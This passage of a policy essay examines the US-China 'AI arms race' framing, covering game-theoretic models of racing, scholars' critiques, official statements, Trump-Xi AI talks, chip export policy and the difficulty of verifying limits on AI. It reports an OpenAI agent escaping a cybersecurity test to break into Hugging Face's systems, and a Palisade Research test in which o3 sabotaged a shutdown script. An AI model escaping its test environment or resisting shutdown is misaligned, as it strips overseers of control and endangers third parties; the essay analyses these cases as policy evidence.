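This gives some support to Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for building a lead and using it to work on safety. In the model, the laggard's AI is dangerous only if the laggard wins, so the risk of catastrophe falls from 15% if both race to about 3% if the leader pauses. But the model assumes the lead already exists and leaves out the danger of racing to get one. It also assumes that the leader cares enough about catastrophe to pause. Rendall and colleagues doubt this of the current Trump administration, which they say has shown little concern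 about whether superintelligence would do what people want. They add that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China not to attack while America pulls ahead.

### Whether governments agree about the danger

The probability of disaster, *p*, can only be estimated. Roussel and colleagues base their figure of 15% on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which, depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of a disastrous outcome. The typical estimate for human extinction is about 5%. In the illustrative game, 15% is just enough to make mutual restraint stable, so 5% is too low. But if the disaster counts as −100 instead of −10, even 2% is enough. Disagreements about how bad a catastrophe would be can therefore matter as much as disagreements about how likely it is.

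A government's choices depend on what its leaders believe, whether or not they are right, as Karl Mueller says of deterrence in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. If leaders dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, as Rendall and colleagues think they may, they will not feel the fear that is supposed to stop them from racing. Leaders who do believe in the danger might still accept it. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

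One optimistic government is enough to start a race. Suppose America puts the chance of disaster at 20% and China puts it at 5%. With the payoffs in the table, China does better by racing whatever America does. America knows this, so it races too, although it thinks racing is much more dangerous than China does. The same can happen if both governments put the chance at 20% but each thinks the other puts it at 5%. Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that both countries see the same risks and rewards. They say that in practice, cooperation would require both governments to share information and check each other's commitments.

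Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see the danger, and point to the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. But signing a statement of concern requires almost no sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of what a government would give up to avoid the risk.

The games also assume that going slower is safer. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the same volume as Mueller that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments are likely to misjudge each other. She thinks a faster and more open race might shorten that period. Miles Brundage, who works on AI policy, replies in another chapter that competition already leads companies to neglect safety, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Kreps's argument is mainly about war between states, so it does little to address the worry that nobody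 can control the AI. It also depends on the race being open, but competitors have good reasons to keep secrets.

### More than two racers

Trust gets harder as the number of competitors grows. Suppose a country has eight rivals, each 90% likely to hold back. Suppose also that if just one of them races, it does as much harm as the lone rival in the 20% game. The chance that all eight hold back is 43%, just short of the 44% the country needs. Rendall and colleagues describe a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse", in which many groups can each take a risky step and the least cautious one decides for everybody. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects to build AGI in 37 countries.

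Few of those projects could afford to compete at the frontier today. Roussel and colleagues defend their two-player model by arguing that very few countries have the computing power and talent to build superintelligence. This is reasonable for now, but Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let others build it on widely available hardware.

The United States is not really a single player either. Grace points out that most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might care a lot. A founder who valued winning at 30 instead of 5 would want to race alone until the chance of disaster passed 67%.

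## How far the critiques have reached officials

Most critics of the race framing want governments to behave differently. They could have influenced officials' language, their policies or the reasons they give for them. Changes in language are the weakest evidence of influence, because a government can drop a phrase before a summit and change nothing else. Policy changes are better evidence, but a government may do what critics recommend for its own reasons. The clearest sign of persuasion would be an official defending a policy with the critics' own arguments, such as that leads in AI do not last or that American speeches frighten China.

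Officials in Washington have taken up some of the critics' proposals but very few of their arguments.

### How much the scholars agree

Hatz has rather thin evidence for her finding that scholars tend to reject the arms race label for AI competition as a whole. Her review covers only works in English that draw on nuclear history, so it leaves out much of what security scholars write about AI. She supports the claim that scholars agree by citing a 2019 article by Matthijs Maas and a 2023 article by Katja Grace, who is not a security scholar.

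Published work probably also exaggerates how many scholars reject the arms race label, because those who are happy with it have little reason to write an article saying so. Measuring scholars' views would take a poll that asks separately about military AI, economic competition and superintelligence, because someone could see an arms race in one and not in the others.

Many of the scholars Hatz reviewed still write about a race, often a "technology race" or even a "technological arms race". The White House also used the word when it called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". The objections that apply to that title are that the race has no finish line and that nobody can hold a lead for long. Wallace's definition of an arms race is not an objection to it, because the title leaves out the word "arms".

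### Critics in the Pentagon

In its March 2021 report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence argued for racing but also made some of the case for caution. That May, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, signed a memo directing the Pentagon to put its ethical principles for AI into practice. One principle is that people must be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. The memo addresses Paul Scharre's worry about unreliable weapons, but an official could sign it and still believe there is a race.

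Some critics have held Pentagon posts. Scharre had left long before he published his 2021 article against the arms race label. Michael Horowitz published his work on AI before he joined the Pentagon under President Biden. He compared AI to electricity in 2018, and in January 2021 he and Scharre proposed confidence-building measures for military AI, which are steps such as notifications and hotlines that reduce mistrust without limiting weapons.

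Horowitz's office led the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In February 2023 the United States launched a non-binding declaration on the responsible military use of AI. More than 50 countries have joined it, though China has not. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, much as the Commission had proposed.

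So at least one prominent critic helped make policy that resembled his recommendations. But these measures govern how armed forces use AI and do not slow its development. In August 2023 the Pentagon also announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset the size of China's forces.

### Biden's chip controls

Other officials in the Biden administration were acting on the idea of a race to AGI. According to Transformer, the October 2022 restrictions on chip exports came partly from a belief that the first country to build AGI would gain irreversible dominance. After OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, senior officials grew more worried about AGI. Many people in Washington came to believe that AGI was close and would arrive suddenly.

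The Commission had more success with its advice on competing than with its advice on caution. It had asked for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Spending rose more slowly than it had asked, but the controls followed within two years.

*Wired*, as cited by Transformer, traced the chip controls to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and in the White House science office, including Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. CSET is the research center that counted how often journalists describe AI as a race. Buchanan had written *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), a book about how the security dilemma works in hacking.

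Officials can therefore know about the security dilemma and still choose to race. Buchanan understood it as well as most of the critics. He and his colleagues presumably thought that provoking China was a smaller danger than letting it catch up, a judgment that Jervis's theory does not rule out.

### "Winning the Race"

President Trump kept the race framing but drew a different conclusion from it. Biden had combined the chip controls with an executive order that made AI companies report on safety. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Six months later his White House published its AI Action Plan, whose main goal is "dominance in this global race", as Arbel and Tokson recount. It promises to cut "red tape" and says America must win this race as it won the space race.

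One passage in the plan closely resembles Jeffrey Ding's work. It says the main obstacle to benefiting from AI may be how slowly large organizations adopt it, rather than a shortage of good models. The text doesn't show whether Ding or any other critic influenced its drafters. The plan treats wide use as a way to win the race, whereas Ding's theory gives reasons to doubt that being first matters much.

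Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is further from the critics. When he ordered the armed forces to put AI into a range of military systems, he said that military AI would be a race "and therefore speed wins". He added that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do quite what people intend. Scharre thinks nearly the opposite, and worries that armed forces will field AI before they have tested it properly.

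Members of both parties in Congress talk about AI as a competition with China. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, wants to beat China by innovating faster rather than burdening developers with "European style regulations". Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that if America falls behind China on AI, it will "fall behind everywhere".

### The replies to the September appeals

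In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code and AI models. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Axadle's *US Politicians Back AI Development Despite Industry Warnings*. A few days later, on September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay saying that companies must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed it.

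Amodei is not a critic of the race framing. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes him as saying that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", and he wanted America to keep restricting chip exports. An official could have accepted his proposal and still seen AI development as a race.

House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a government moratorium the next day "because China will overlap us" (TheWrap, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). But he said it would be fine if the companies wanted to slow down. Two days later he said that AI companies can regulate themselves (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

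This is an odd position for someone worried about losing a race. If America would lose its lead by slowing down, it would lose it whether Congress or the companies made the decision. Johnson may have meant that companies would know when to speed up again and Congress would not. Otherwise, his remarks make more sense as an objection to regulation than as a view about China.

On the same day as Johnson's interview, Trump told CBS News, "Who wins AI wins," and complained that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". On September 14 he wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Black Enterprise's *Trump Condemns Warnings From AI Experts As A ‘Sick Conspiracy’* (2026). Vice President JD Vance was milder. He said the administration wanted to regulate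 AI "smartly" but warned that America was still competing with China.

Trump disagrees with people who fear losing control of AI, both about China and about how dangerous AI is. Convincing him that China was not trying to build superintelligence might therefore only make him more confident of winning.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has handled much of the diplomacy with China on AI, and his remarks are harder to classify. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On September 8, four days before Amodei's essay, he said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away (The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). Bessent seems to have been answering Americans who object to data centers near their homes.

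After the essay, an interviewer asked Bessent whether he shared Trump's opposition to stricter oversight, and he replied that people were responsible, not AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, he later told Axios that AI companies must take responsibility for the risks they create.

In early August, the administration introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models before their release. Axadle says it is still unclear what the review covers and requires.

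### What Trump and Xi agreed

During these arguments in Washington, the US and Chinese governments were negotiating about AI. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026.

| Date | What happened | Who announced it |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | The leaders agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI | China's foreign ministry |
| September, Washington | They set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents | Both governments |
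| November 2–3, Washington | A military working group on crisis communication met for the first time | The Pentagon, which gave no details of any agreements |
| November 19, Shenzhen | The leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent, in a television interview |

The biggest recent change in official vocabulary came in the September fact sheet and was unrelated to the critiques. Trump and Xi agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because Trump thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore not necessarily about AI more capable than any human.

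The incident channel and the dialogue are confidence-building measures of the kind Horowitz and Scharre had wanted, and some of Bessent's reasons for them resemble the critics'. In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on November 10, he said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", which is a standard remedy for a security dilemma. He expected the two countries to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He made his remark that nothing else would matter at an event held by Breitbart News, a right-wing outlet, and the change of audience may explain some of the difference between the two statements.

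When Bessent announced the agreement on military decisions, he said it had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. He did not say that the race was a mistake. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appears in no written statement from the summit. Bessent also described it inconsistently, first saying it covered "any military decisions", then speaking only of a "major military operation". An air defense system that fires automatically at incoming missiles might break the first version of the rule but not the second.

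Trump was blunter about the limits of cooperation. After the September summit, he said that America is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said America led by a year or more, which is longer than most published estimates, and cited that lead as a reason not to share more with China. In Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

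These remarks weaken one of the better arguments for racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted America to have a long lead so that it could use part of it to make AI safe. Trump believes America has such a lead, but he has ruled out slowing down to use it that way.

The summits also pose a problem for the critics. Arbel and Tokson write that cooperation on safety standards is inconceivable if the only question is who finishes first. Trump talks about winning at least as much as Biden did, yet his administration plans to exchange testing methods with China. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise agreed to freeze their missile numbers during an arms race. Governments that believe they are in a race can still see a point in talking to their rivals, at least about accidents and misunderstandings. So far, though, the talks have produced no agreement to develop AI more slowly.

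Recent events probably did more than scholarship to bring about the talks. In Reporter.gr's *Μπέσεντ*, a Greek account of his CNBC interview, Bessent says the incident channel could cover runaway AI agents and non-state hackers and bioweapon makers. The year's incidents and new models had made these dangers vivid. The dangers have little to do with whether AI is a general-purpose technology or how long a lead lasts.

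Early nuclear policy offers a precedent. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz reviews, found that between 1944 and 1951 the shock of the atomic bomb led governments to consider proposals that would normally have seemed naive, including international control of nuclear technology. Those proposals failed as the Cold War set in.

The new channels could also fail when the two countries most need them. In August 2022 China suspended a military hotline with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two governments agreed to restore it but made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

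### What the chip sales show

Since December 2025 the United States has allowed licensed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip one tier below the company's best. China needs such chips to train AI, so selling them is a strange policy if, as Bessent put it, there would be "no day after tomorrow" should China win.

An official persuaded by the critics might allow chip sales to China in order to reduce its fears, or because trade makes both countries richer. American officials have mostly given other reasons. In July 2025, as Nvidia prepared to resume sales of a weaker chip, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. When Trump approved sales of the H200, he said the US government would take 25% of the proceeds.

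Trump's reason is commercial, while Lutnick's is to beat China by keeping it dependent. Lutnick shares one premise with critics of the export controls, that cutting China off encourages it to make its own chips. These critics see that as an example of how each country's measures provoke the other, whereas Lutnick saw a risk that America would lose a market.

Lutnick's plan has fared poorly since then. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build up its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Export controls may have encouraged this effort, but allowing sales has not ended it.

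On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again, including on data centers outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a friendly meeting that left the dispute over chips unresolved. If the administration had accepted the argument about provocation, it would probably have chosen another week. The timing may also reflect domestic politics, since Washington was preoccupied with allegations of Chinese spying around Nvidia, which China's government calls groundless.

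The sales are better evidence that officials do not take their own language literally. A government that believed everything depended on this race would be unlikely to let companies sell advanced chips to its rival in exchange for a share of the revenue.

### Why officials keep the race framing

One explanation is that the framing is useful. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri describes the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". It makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow companies down considerably, and the extra speed makes the country safer overall. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are false. He argues that the belief survives because companies want freedom from oversight, politicians like simple stories, and the public is ready to see competition everywhere.

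Johnson's remarks fit this account well, but the framing does not always prevent regulation. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban warned that America would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Biden believed in the race but still imposed safety reporting. The framing does not reliably secure funding either, since Congress has not provided most of the money the Pentagon requested for drones and AI.

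Biden's advisers told Axios on background that nothing but beating China mattered, which suggests that many of them believed the framing. One would expect officials who used it only as a tool to talk differently in private. This is not proof, because the advisers were still talking to journalists.

The critics have also failed to find a slogan as simple as "Who wins AI wins". Scharre's "adoption competition" needs a paragraph of explanation, and Arbel and Tokson's alternative, American leadership "defined by effectiveness and safety", is generic. Agreeing on a slogan is harder because the critics disagree about what is wrong with the framing.

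The people who most fear losing control of AI have a short slogan, "ban superintelligence." It has some support in Congress, where Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for a ban and an urgent pause in advanced AI development. But an official could support a ban without accepting any of Ding's or Scharre's arguments that AI is not an arms race.

Officials may also find it safer to overestimate a rival. An official who dismissed a real race would be blamed for losing it, while the experts who exaggerated the missile gap faced few consequences. Abiri cites work by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon on biases that lead people to favor hawkish policies. This would help explain why people in both parties keep the same framing despite quite different views on regulation.

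The critics often leave officials with a good reason to stay ahead. Arbel and Tokson say that an American lead is worth having, as it would be in any globally competitive industry. They object to treating it as so valuable that the government should stop weighing the costs and benefits of regulation. An official could accept nearly all of their article and still want better chips than China's, more data centers and faster adoption by the armed forces. Those policies would probably still sound like an attempt to win a race if the official described them in a speech.

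## What the critiques imply for restraint

Rejecting the arms race label for AI competition leaves open how fast the United States should develop AI. Critics of the label give conflicting advice about this, even when they start from the same premise. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon, and he wants countries to compete more carefully. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, describe AI in much the same way but conclude that arms control cannot work and that the United States should develop AI as fast as it can.

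Restraint covers several policies that a government could adopt separately. It could test military AI more thoroughly without slowing down AI companies. It could slow the companies down without a treaty, or sign a treaty that limits only how armies use AI.

### Competing more carefully

Scharre asks for the least restraint. He points out that a country can admit that competition in space or nuclear weapons is dangerous without disarming on its own, and he thinks the same is true of AI. He wants the United States to keep adopting military AI while trying to shape how everyone competes.

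Scharre's main recommendation, better testing, does not depend on what China does. Some senior defense officials have described safety and ethics as a burden that America carries and its rivals do not. Scharre thinks this is a mistake, because an army is stronger in the long run if its weapons do what it intends.

Scharre also wants to persuade rivals to test their own systems. A government could explain how it tests AI without giving away technical details, and could spend visibly on testing and safety research. Political scientists call such spending a costly signal, which is more convincing than a speech because an insincere government would be unlikely to pay for it. He suggests joint declarations, codes of conduct and other confidence-building measures as well, though he warns that Russia and China may not take part in good faith.

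Testing requires little sacrifice and is hard to object to, but it addresses only one of Scharre's two worries. It makes accidents less likely but does little about the pressure to automate, because a drone swarm that works perfectly gives the enemy at least as much reason to take its own soldiers out of the loop as one that sometimes fails.

Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, wanted more cooperation. They thought the United States should stay ahead in military and intelligence uses of AI, but that leading the world also meant setting rules and sharing the benefits. They called for official talks with China and Russia on nuclear command, military AI and safety. They also wanted American and Chinese researchers to work together on problems such as disaster response and pandemic prevention, which would mean sharing data and software.

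Washington and Beijing have since started some of these talks. Sharing software is harder to recommend than it was in 2019, when Pascal and Hwang expected AI to improve weapons only incrementally for the foreseeable future. The best general models can now help with medical research and break into computer networks. Dodge and Hochberg cite the discouraging precedent of Atoms for Peace, a program that President Eisenhower proposed in 1953. Under it, the United States and others shared civilian nuclear technology, and some of the equipment and trained people ended up in weapons programs.

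### Slowing down at home

The law professors Arbel and Tokson want governments to treat AI like prescription drugs, cars or coal-fired power plants, weighing each product's benefits against its harms. They expect companies would still compete hard and progress would not stall. But without the excuse of a race, they argue, developers would take the time to test their systems and add safeguards, if only to avoid being sued. They also mention "measured pacing" of the most advanced AI as an option that the race framing hides.

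"Pacing the frontier" became a slogan in 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies signed a petition with that title. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines it as moderating when AI above a certain level of capability is developed in a given country or worldwide. By this definition, a rule that slows one company but not its competitors achieves very little. The group has published a plan for international pacing, but thinks it may be good to start with domestic rules.

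Arbel and Tokson argue that a leader's advances leak, so the faster America develops AI, the sooner China will have similar systems. If they are right, American restraint would also slow China. This is their response to the objection that restraint would let China catch up.

A long American pause would probably lose the United States some of its lead permanently and some only temporarily, because Chinese companies copy a great deal but also innovate. If a follower three months behind did nothing but copy, it would draw level during a three-month pause by copying the leader's earlier work. It would then have nothing left to copy until the leader resumed, and three months after that the old gap would be back. A follower that could do its own research would use the pause to overtake the leader.

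Rendall and colleagues are more worried about superintelligence than most critics of the race framing, but have less faith in limits. They question whether anyone could verify a moratorium and whether states would accept the monitoring it would require. They are more hopeful about safety research, which a country can begin without a treaty.

Rendall and colleagues take their model from the permissive action link, a device that stops anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorization. The United States told the Soviet Union about this technology during the Cold War because an unauthorized Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Similarly, no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. A country that discovered how to control one would therefore have a reason to tell the others, and they would have a reason to listen. Rendall and colleagues suggest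 bringing Chinese experts into the existing international forums on AI safety as a first step.

The comparison works well for motives but less well for what a country would give away. A lock does not make a bomb more powerful, but a method that makes AI reliably do what its owner wants also makes it more useful, including to an army. Safety research could also encourage racing. In the two-country game of shared risk, cutting the chance of disaster from 20% to 10% makes racing attractive again. Sharing research would still be worthwhile if countries are going to race anyway, but it may not do much to stop them.

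### Denying inputs and going faster

The most direct case against restraint comes from Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that can be counted and capped by treaty. The same model can write a legal brief or draft a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no difference. They think countries are really competing over computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity, and that none of these can be inspected or capped.

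They also distrust China's reasons for proposing international rules. China is behind in advanced models and the chips to run them, so slowing everyone down would help it. It could also cheat more easily, because American courts would enforce a treaty at home while the Communist Party would ignore it. They cite Germany, which violated the Treaty of Versailles without serious consequences, and the Soviet Union, which they say had an extremely poor record of keeping arms control agreements.

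Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to exploit its advantages instead. It and its allies would deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea advanced chips, chipmaking tools, software, expertise and cloud computing. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that these bottlenecks could last five to ten years. In the meantime, they think the only plausible way to keep a military lead is to move as fast as possible.

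Their point about cheating is serious, because a treaty that only one side obeys could leave that side worse off than no treaty. They also disagree with Niall Ferguson's argument for détente. He thinks America should talk to China now because China is behind and has a reason to make a deal, while they think America should refuse because China is behind.

To keep advanced chips away from China, however, governments have to know who owns them and where they are, and the same records would help to enforce a cap. Dodge and Hochberg describe how leaky the present controls are. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with lying about where servers containing restricted Nvidia chips were going. If stricter enforcement can fix this, computing power is not as hard to monitor as they say. Denial's real advantage over a cap is that it does not require Beijing's cooperation.

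Dodge and Hochberg also say little about how America would stay in control of what it built. They cite a 2025 test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in seven. Dodge and Hochberg describe AI as developing "a mind of their own" and consider this a reason to control its spread. But if American models resist shutdown, keeping them from China solves only part of the problem.

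According to a note at the end of the article, Claude 4.7 wrote most of the section containing the category-error argument, using ideas from a conversation with one of the authors. This doesn't affect whether the argument is right.

### Getting through the uncertain years

Sarah Kreps wants speed for a different reason, which is to shorten the uncertain period before AGI. In her chapter of the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues, she assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. She compares the wait to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

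Kreps suggests that AGI might make crises easier to manage, provided governments and companies can see roughly how far their rivals have got, for example from published test results and the amount of computing power they use. A government considering a blockade could simulate how the other side would interpret it. Kreps imagines countries and companies each running their own simulators but using common formats, so that rivals would at least be working from similar forecasts.

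Her argument depends heavily on when AGI arrives. If it is 20 years away, speeding up could remove years of uncertainty. Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, the period of uncertainty is already short, and hurrying would mainly reduce the time for testing.

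Openness also seems to do more than speed to ease fears of falling behind. Better intelligence in 1961 ended the American panic over a missile gap, whereas the earlier rush to build missiles had not. Governments could publish test results and the size of training runs while developing AI slowly. Kreps concedes that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that reveals its progress while its rival hides may be at a disadvantage. Developing AI faster does not remove the temptation to hide progress, and might strengthen it.

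Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, suggests an easier way to reduce the danger. He advises a leading country with a nervous rival not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces. He admits that the US government has less influence over such talk than AI companies, which need to impress investors.

### Why limits on AI are hard to check

Countries can improve their own testing without checking on anyone else, but most agreements to limit AI would need some way to detect cheating. *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 study of 24 weapon technologies by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explains why cheating is easier to detect with some technologies than with others. The study starts from the fact that nearly all military technology has civilian uses.

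One factor in restraint is how easily an outsider can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. The harder it is to tell the two versions apart, the more closely inspectors have to look.

How widely armies and businesses use a technology also affects whether states will accept inspections. If it is almost everywhere, inspectors checking one weapon will see many unrelated secrets, so a state will be reluctant to let them in.

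| | Few uses | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognize** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Military version hard to recognize** | Nuclear fuel plants: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections. Warships had big guns and heavy armor, so each country's spies could tell what the others were building. Nuclear plants are harder to monitor, because the same equipment can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. But states have allowed inspectors inside because a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. When West Germany considered the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, its officials worried that Soviet inspectors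 would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they did not mention any wider danger to the country's security.

In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban on anti-satellite weapons, because some spacecraft built for other purposes could also attack satellites. Inspections might have helped, but the administration thought they could reveal too much about American military and civilian space systems.

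The difference between a civilian and a military AI system may be hidden in its code, and an inspector who could read that code might learn about many other weapons and products. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control, and they expect AI to fall into it. They therefore reject the idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants.

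Their theory explains the record well, but only a minority of the 24 technologies are in the dead zone, so the evidence about it comes from few cases. They also deliberately set aside politics, so two governments that badly wanted a deal might accept more intrusion than these cases suggest.

Governments can also make a military technology easier to recognize. Long-range rockets were never in the dead zone, because they have few uses. But in the 1960s, space rockets and nuclear missiles looked alike and stood on similar launch pads. By the 1970s, the superpowers were keeping their missiles in underground silos at remote sites, where nobody could mistake them for space rockets. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe build on this example by proposing an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Members would make military AI recognizable with digital watermarks, special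 chips or separate networks. Other countries would have to follow the same rules to buy advanced military AI from members.

Some security scholars think companies might join efforts at restraint for commercial reasons. American chemical companies took part in the ban on chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

The cartel would not slow AI down, and a watermark identifies only the systems that a government admits are military. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the arrangement could work only if a secret head start would be short and not very valuable. Someone who thinks a few months' lead in superintelligence would be decisive has no reason to trust the arrangement.

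*Dual Use Deception* suggests regulating how states use AI instead of what AI they have. Other countries can often see the effects of an attack even when they cannot see the software behind it, though by then the damage is done. The understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should be involved in military decisions is a rule of this type, but a poor one, because someone looking at a bombed building cannot tell whether a person approved the strike.

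### Whether computing clusters are an exception

The hardware used to train AI is harder to hide than the software. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while letting people keep using today's safe applications. Much of the proposal is about verification because the two sides do not trust each other.

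A limit on the size of training runs avoids the problem of telling military AI from civilian AI, because a run above the limit would be a violation whether it was for a hospital or an air force. Frontier training also needs huge numbers of scarce chips and a lot of electricity. Kreps thinks tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring energy use could show what a rival is doing without intrusive inspections.

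How well this would work depends on what the agreement limits:

| What the agreement limits | What outsiders can see | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| The size of data centers | Buildings, power lines and cooling systems | A count of the chips inside |
| The size of training runs | Heavy use of electricity | Proof that the chips are not training a model |
| Research into better algorithms | Almost nothing | Access to researchers and their code |

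The middle row is the difficult one, because a data center that is answering millions of customers' questions also uses a lot of power. To prove that it was not training a new model, its owner would have to reveal something about what the chips were doing. Revealing more than necessary would bring back the problem of exposed secrets, because a data center, unlike a nuclear plant, may also be running software for banks, hospitals and the armed forces.

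Better algorithms would also weaken the limit over time. Suppose they halve the computing power needed for a given capability every year. A project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 12,500 in three years, and inspectors still looking for clusters of 100,000 would miss it. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would cover more ordinary businesses and require more inspections. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to defeat such limits in the long run.

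Large computing clusters are more like nuclear plants than most AI is, because they are big, expensive and hard to hide. An agreement on the size of data centers therefore looks feasible while frontier AI still depends on them, though that dependence is probably temporary. An agreement on what happens inside them would need better tools or more trust.

Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* describes Anthropic's suggestion of a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development. Anthropic said the leading companies would all have to join and show credibly that they had slowed down. It offered the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The comparison understates how hard it would be to verify limits on AI. The 1987 treaty banned a type of missile that both sides could recognize, and inspectors could confirm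 that the other side had eliminated its stock, which they could not do for an algorithm. Even for missiles, Vaynman and Volpe note, the two governments agreed to end inspections after a set period, which limited how much each could learn about the other's forces.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the company's security and its methods for making AI do what people intend. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research would continue.

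According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had already forced OpenAI to pause training once that year. As the headline implies, AI companies face much the same prisoner's dilemma as countries.

Six weeks seems long compared with the American lead. Sebastian Raschka estimates that the best open-weight Chinese model was 93 days behind the best closed model in early December. If all American frontier development paused for 42 days while China's continued, the gap would shrink by 45%, to 51 days. The reduction in the lead would be temporary to the extent that Chinese companies rely on copying.

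Going by their published arguments, the various writers would probably judge the delay like this:

| Who | Likely verdict |
|---|---|
| Scharre | Worthwhile if the time goes into testing, but no substitute for the Pentagon testing its own systems |
| Pascal and Hwang | Compatible with American leadership, and most useful if it leads to talks with China |
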